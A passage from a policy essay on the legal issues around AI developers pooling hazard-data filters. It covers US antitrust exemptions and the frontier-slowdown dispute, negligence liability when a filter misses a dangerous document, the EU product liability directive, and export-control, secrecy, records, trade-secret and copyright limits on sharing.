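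A binding threshold is a harder case. The companies could describe it as assistance, but a court might see it as an agreement to limit training, which requires advance notice, so giving notice would be the cautious choice. The bill also says that its protection for exchanging information does not permit boycotts, so A, B and C couldn't use that protection to justify shutting out D.

That ban on boycotts applies only to agreements to exchange information and assistance, not to agreements to delay or limit AI, although the sponsors' summary lists boycotts without qualification among the things that stay illegal. A lawyer might argue that a boycott withholding a hazard classifier escapes the ban, because the classifier is itself an AI model and withholding it limits the "use" of AI. The argument seems weak, but Congress could rule it out by extending the ban to both kinds of agreement.

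Even the pool would be protected only under certain conditions. The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it had acted in good faith. It would also have to prove that security was its "exclusive purpose", meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct served other purposes. A plaintiff could argue that saving $5 million was a substantial purpose of the pool. The companies would want records showing that they had joined to get better filters and that the savings were incidental.

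Each recipient would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the shared material. A company would probably comply if it used the labels only to clean training data and test its models, but it might not if it used them to improve an ordinary science model.

The government could also ask a court to stop an exchange by showing that sharing was likely to increase the overall security risk. This could matter more for hazard data than for most other information. If a custodian had poor security, the Department of Justice could argue that collecting the documents in one place had created a greater danger than the filter removed, and it could win even if the companies had acted in good faith.

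The bill has not become law. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. By then, AI companies had begun asking for permission to slow development together, and the exemption had become part of a much larger debate.

### The argument about pacing the frontier

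In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development, an idea that became known as pacing the frontier. He said the companies would need an exemption from the usual limits on cooperation between competitors. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

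An agreement to slow down carries much more antitrust risk than any sensible agreement to share a filter. Felstead writes that a coordinated pause could easily look like a restriction on output, one of the main things Congress passed the Sherman Act to prevent. Just Security likewise warns that coordinating limited releases could be illegal per se. Pooling labels, by contrast, doesn't limit how many models each company releases or how soon.

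Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was concerned that regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging". The article describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

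Critics of corporate power also objected to the request for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called it "a ruse". Their article still proposes a way to structure safety talks between companies.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on 18 September. Their suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

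The case relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. These are allegations, and the defendants could answer that announcing similar opinions is not an agreement.

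Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of unnamed experts in November whether companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. Most thought existing law could distinguish real safety work from a cartel, and several suggested business review letters or advisory opinions. One wanted a government regulator to set rules instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives. At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

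### Which objections apply to a shared filter

Pooling labels doesn't give customers fewer or later products, so the main objection to a slowdown doesn't apply to it. The objection applies in part to a binding threshold, which could make every participating model worse at the same kinds of science. The plaintiffs in the consumer suit allege an agreement to slow product improvement, and a lawyer in a similar case could argue that a strict threshold does this.

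Ferguson's objection applies to a hazard filter only if large companies lobby for a law requiring developers to use one while sharing a good one just among themselves. That would create the barrier to competitors that he described. The objection has little force if D can use the same filter on the same terms. Hanley and Rao's accusation of a ruse is also easier to answer when the companies are giving smaller rivals a useful tool than when they are asking for permission to release less.

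One expert in the Chamber's group warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. This is a strong objection to a threshold that A, B and C write for themselves, as the steel companies' behaviour shows, but a much weaker one to pooled labels, which no one has to use. Another expert feared that courts would start excusing harm to competition whenever a company could point to some social benefit. The pool avoids that problem because the companies can defend it on the ordinary ground that it gives them a better and cheaper filter.

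The plaintiffs' argument in *Buist v. Anthropic* could still make companies nervous about sharing filters. If asking for an exemption can become evidence of a conspiracy, a lawyer may advise against asking for one, even for a harmless project. Meetings about filters would also give competitors a chance to discuss release dates. A custodian can reduce that risk by keeping written agendas and having an antitrust lawyer attend, as a trade association would. It would be sensible to keep the filter project separate from any talks about slowing down, with different staff and no shared meetings.

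The Banks and Schiff bill puts sharing hazard data and coordinating release dates in one exemption. Someone who wants companies to share the data but doesn't trust them to coordinate release dates has to accept both or neither. Congress could instead pass only the protection for sharing information and assistance. The Department of Justice and the FTC could act sooner by issuing a statement like the one from 2014. The new statement could give pooling labelled hazard data as an example of lawful cooperation, and a joint refusal to share with a rival as an example of what to avoid.

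## Who is liable when a shared filter fails, and which other laws restrict sharing?

Companies that can lawfully pool their filters may still fear lawsuits when a filter fails. There is no known court decision about a hazard filter. Under existing US law, the developer that released the model would probably face the strongest claim. Victims could also have a claim against the custodian, and might prefer to sue it if it had more money than the developer. Other laws limit what organisations can share, and generally restrict the hazardous documents more than the classifier.

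### A filter that misses a document

Suppose a non-profit custodian offers a free hazard classifier, trained on labels from a large AI company. A small developer uses the classifier to filter its corpus. The classifier misses a scanned Russian report on purifying a toxin, because the labelled examples included almost no Russian. The developer trains a model on the report and publishes the weights. An attacker downloads the model, follows its instructions and poisons 12 people, whose losses come to $30 million.

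The victims have an obvious claim against the attacker, who meant to hurt them. But the attacker is unlikely to have $30 million, so the victims' lawyers would consider claims against everyone else involved.

Most of those claims would be for negligence. The victims would have to show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their losses. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The victims therefore needn't have used the model or signed anything.

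Giving the model away would not protect the developer from liability. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the supposed immunity of open-source AI rests on a discredited theory that once shielded charities from lawsuits. The same reasoning applies to a custodian that gives away a filter.

The developer's best defense may be that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to accept this defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable. A developer that filtered its data for weapons knowledge would struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, and states could differ in how they treat AI developers.

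The attacker's effort might also matter. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a developer should be able to blame a jailbreak only if it was sophisticated. By that standard, the developer would have a better defense if the attacker had spent weeks retraining the model than if the attacker had just asked it a question.

Victims might prefer a claim that doesn't require proof of carelessness. Some product-liability claims don't, but van der Merwe and colleagues found that US courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. That may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot proceed. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* goes further and compares advanced AI with blasting, where a company can be liable for harm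 however careful it was. Courts rarely extend that kind of liability to new activities.

### Does using a shared filter show reasonable care?

Using a respected filter would help the developer's defense but wouldn't guarantee its success. Courts treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but even full compliance with regulations usually isn't a complete defense. For example, if the custodian had said that it tested the filter only in English, a developer with a largely Russian corpus should have taken further precautions. Government guidance may also affect what courts consider reasonable, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes.

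A free filter could also make developers that ignore it look careless. One contested test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that filtering lowers the chance of a $2 billion disaster by one in 10,000 (both invented figures):

expected harm prevented = 1/10,000 × $2 billion = $200,000

If building a filter costs $1 million, a developer that doesn't build one is excused under this test. If the developer can get a shared filter free and run it for $105,000, the higher of the earlier estimates for 10 trillion tokens, the test suggests it should do so. The comparison should also count any useful science the filter removes, which could reverse that second conclusion.

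The developer couldn't defend itself just by showing that its competitors don't filter either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost two barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a US appeals court still held these tugs' owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

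Victims of an unfiltered model would also have to prove that filtering would probably have prevented the attack. Suppose that the shared filter lowers the risk of an attack from 10 in a million to 4 in a million:

chance that the filter would have prevented a given attack = (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 60%

This is above the usual standard of 50%, so the victims could win. If the filter lowered the risk only to 7 in a million, the chance would be 30% and they would probably lose. Failing to use a filter therefore creates much liability only if the filter would have more than halved the risk. The filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic removed about a third of the measured knowledge. If the risk of an attack fell by the same proportion, which is a big assumption, a developer that didn't use that filter could probably defend itself.

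### The custodian and the company that supplied the labels

US law doesn't normally require anyone to protect strangers from a third party. But many states make an exception for people who take on a safety service for someone else, following section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The victims would have to show that the custodian should have recognised its service as necessary for protecting others and that it performed the service carelessly. They would also have to show at least one of the following:

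- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the custodian had taken over a duty that the developer owed them
- the harm resulted from the developer's or the victims' reliance on the custodian

A California appeals court applied this rule in 2018, after a tractor killed a 19-year-old dairy worker. Under a handshake agreement, the dairy paid a consultant $24,000 a year for help with matters including safety training and inspections. The consultant said that it only assisted and that the dairy remained responsible for safety. The court let the parents' claim against the consultant continue because the two sides disputed how much responsibility the consultant had taken on.

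In the filter case, the victims would find it easiest to show reliance. If the developer cancelled plans for its own filter because the custodian offered one, the victims had no other safeguard against the custodian's mistake. It would be harder to show that the custodian increased the risk, since even a faulty filter usually removes some hazardous material.

Even a well-made filter misses some documents, so a single miss doesn't prove carelessness. The custodian would be more likely to be held liable if it had advertised the filter as working in all languages without testing it in Russian, or had known about the gap for six months without warning anyone.

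A custodian can reduce its risk of liability by limiting the service it promises. A ruling published by the Kansas Courts requires evidence that the defendant took on an obligation to provide the service, not merely that it acted. For example, a custodian that offers to score only English-language biology papers has a good argument that it never took on an obligation to flag a report in Russian.

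The company that supplied the labels has a stronger defense, because it never dealt with the developer. In 1998, the California Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against companies that had provided silicone research to a subsidiary that later made breast implants, finding that they couldn't have foreseen the risk to patients. Harm is easier to foresee when labels are made for a weapons filter, so the company should tell the custodian which languages and topics its labels barely cover.

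A government custodian would have further protection. In *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, the Kansas Court of Appeals said that a state agency owed its duty to investigate child abuse to the public, not to individuals. The agency could still take on a duty to a particular person through its actions or an agreement. Federal law also bars many lawsuits over US agencies' policy judgements.

### What a disclaimer can do

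The custodian could make the developer accept the filter "as is", give up the right to sue, and promise to repay the custodian for any damages. Courts often enforce such terms between businesses. But the 12 victims never signed the contract, so it wouldn't stop them from suing. A disclaimer in the model's licence wouldn't stop them either.

The promise to repay is also worth only as much as the developer can pay, so a custodian needs insurance as well as a contract. Suppose a jury assigns the custodian 15% of the blame for $30 million in damages. In states that limit each defendant to its own share, the custodian would owe $4.5 million. Other states may let victims collect the full $30 million from any one defendant. If the developer had no money, paying the full amount would reduce the $75 million endowment from the earlier example to $45 million, and its annual income from $3 million to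 $1.8 million.

### The EU's new rules

Victims could have an easier case in the European Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for countries to apply the rules, which won't cover products put on the market before then. Some countries are late. Austria's government, for example, had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

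The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that published the model would probably be exempt, but a start-up that gave the weights away to attract customers to a paid service might not be. heise online's *Software providers beware* notes that the scope of the exemption is still under discussion.

A custodian that vets its users or seals its classifier may not qualify as open source, because the directive requires that users can freely access, change and redistribute the software. The custodian could still argue that it isn't engaged in commercial activity, but charging developers a fee would weaken that argument. The EU rules could therefore favour releasing a filter to everyone over keeping it secure.

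The directive also treats the parts of a filter differently. Information is not a product under the directive, so it probably doesn't cover a company that supplied labels or a blocklist's author. A classifier running as a scoring service seems to be software, which is a product. No court appears to have decided whether a file of weights on its own is software or information.

Even if the classifier is a product, the victims would have to show that it was defective. For products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. The custodian could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a filter to catch everything. If the filter counts as a component of the model, the custodian could also blame the developer for choosing too high a threshold. But the filter isn't part of what users download, so a court might see it as a tool for making the model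 rather than a component.

If the victims proved a defect, the attacker's involvement would not reduce what the companies owed. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, though countries may remove this defense for some products. The defense wouldn't help the custodian much, because a simple test on Russian documents would have revealed the gap.

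A lawsuit could also threaten the labels' secrecy. Once victims have a plausible claim, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The directive lets judges protect trade secrets and limits disclosure to what is necessary, but it has no specific rule for information that could help someone make a weapon. A custodian should ask for a court-appointed expert to inspect the labels on its own premises.

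The EU has no negligence law specific to AI, so negligence claims currently depend on each country's own law. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the centre-right opposes them (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

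### Laws on the documents and the classifier

Some laws could stop the custodian from sharing the material at all, no matter how good its filter is. The table mainly covers US law, and its entries are judgements.

| Law | Does it restrict labelled hazard data? | Does it restrict classifier weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes, if the data includes unpublished technical details | Possibly; there is no clear public guidance |
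| Nuclear secrecy | Yes, and it can cover privately written material | Possibly, if classified information shaped the labels |
| Public-records law | Agencies may have to release their copies | Agencies may have to release their copies |
| Trade-secret law | Yes, if the owner has kept it secret | Yes, if the owner has kept them secret |
| Copyright | Yes, if it includes other people's documents | Probably much less |

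US export controls cover technical information as well as goods. A developer may need a licence to send controlled information to a foreign developer. It may also need one to show that information to a foreign employee in the US, because the rules treat this as an export to the employee's country.

Most published information is exempt, so a custodian could probably share the Russian report without a licence if it came from an open website. An expert's private note explaining which step in the report works might need one. Classifier weights contain no readable instructions, so they seem less likely to need a licence. But the government restricted foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's newest models at short notice in 2026, so a custodian with foreign users should get official advice. Separate rules forbid knowingly helping certain foreign weapons programmes, even with material that is otherwise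 uncontrolled.

**Nuclear secrecy.** The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the restriction can apply even if a private person wrote it without access to classified material.

In 1979, the government used the act to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. No higher court decided whether the act can restrict such private work. A custodian that collects and labels public documents about nuclear weapons could face the same question, which is another reason to leave nuclear labels with the agencies that already guard such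 information.

**Public-records requests.** Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold classified information, but the act has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption the Navy had relied on did not cover maps of where explosions at one of its bases could cause damage.

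Companies have better protection for commercial secrets. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that business information can count as confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government promises to do the same. A company should therefore get that promise in writing before handing over its labels or classifier. Letting officials inspect the filter on the company's computers would be safer still, because the agency would never hold a copy.

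**Trade secrets.** A company can share a classifier with a custodian and keep trade-secret protection if it takes reasonable steps to keep the classifier secret. Publishing the classifier ends that protection. US trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, which could include training a new classifier on the shared one's scores, so the contract has to forbid this explicitly.

**Copyright.** Labelled hazard data can contain whole journal papers. Sharing the data means copying those papers and could also reveal where they came from. In 2025, a US judge ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought but could not build a library from pirated copies, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A publisher suing an AI company could demand to see what the company had given a custodian.

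Sharing web addresses and labels instead of full texts would reduce the copyright problem, but it would still show attackers where to find the hazardous texts. Sharing a classifier is safer because it outputs scores rather than text, although it can still reveal clues about its training documents.

### Should the law protect those who share?

The Frontier Model Forum has warned that legal exposure discourages sharing. It wants clearer protections and the guidance on antitrust and export-control law that Meserole requested. The Forum is an industry body, but independent scholars share some of its concern. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In the filter case, a custodian that tested Russian documents and found the gap would have created evidence against itself.

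One answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from certain lawsuits if they meet set conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes one for harm that users cause by misusing frontier models. It also offers a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability, immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and a fund that pays victims without finding anyone at fault.

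The main objection to immunity is that a custodian may do less to improve its filter if it doesn't have to pay for the harm that failures cause. Suppose $200,000 of Russian labels would prevent an expected $500,000 of harm (invented figures). A custodian liable for all the harm would save money by buying the labels, but an immune one would not.

The custodian might not buy them under ordinary liability either. If victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, the custodian would expect to save just $125,000. This weakens the objection, but immunity would still remove whatever incentive liability provides and leave victims without compensation.

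The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a better model for filters. It lets US hospitals report mistakes to specialist organisations and generally keeps those reports out of court. Patients can still sue and use their ordinary medical records as evidence. A similar law could protect reports of documents that a filter missed, without protecting a custodian that ignored those reports.

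Developers could receive the weaker kind of safe harbour if they used an audited filter, tested it on their own corpus and acted on any warnings. Victims could still win by showing that a developer had been careless. Congress would have to define an adequate audit. Van der Merwe and colleagues also advise caution about letting compliance with any set of rules block lawsuits. The protection should probably expire after a few years unless evidence shows that the filters work.
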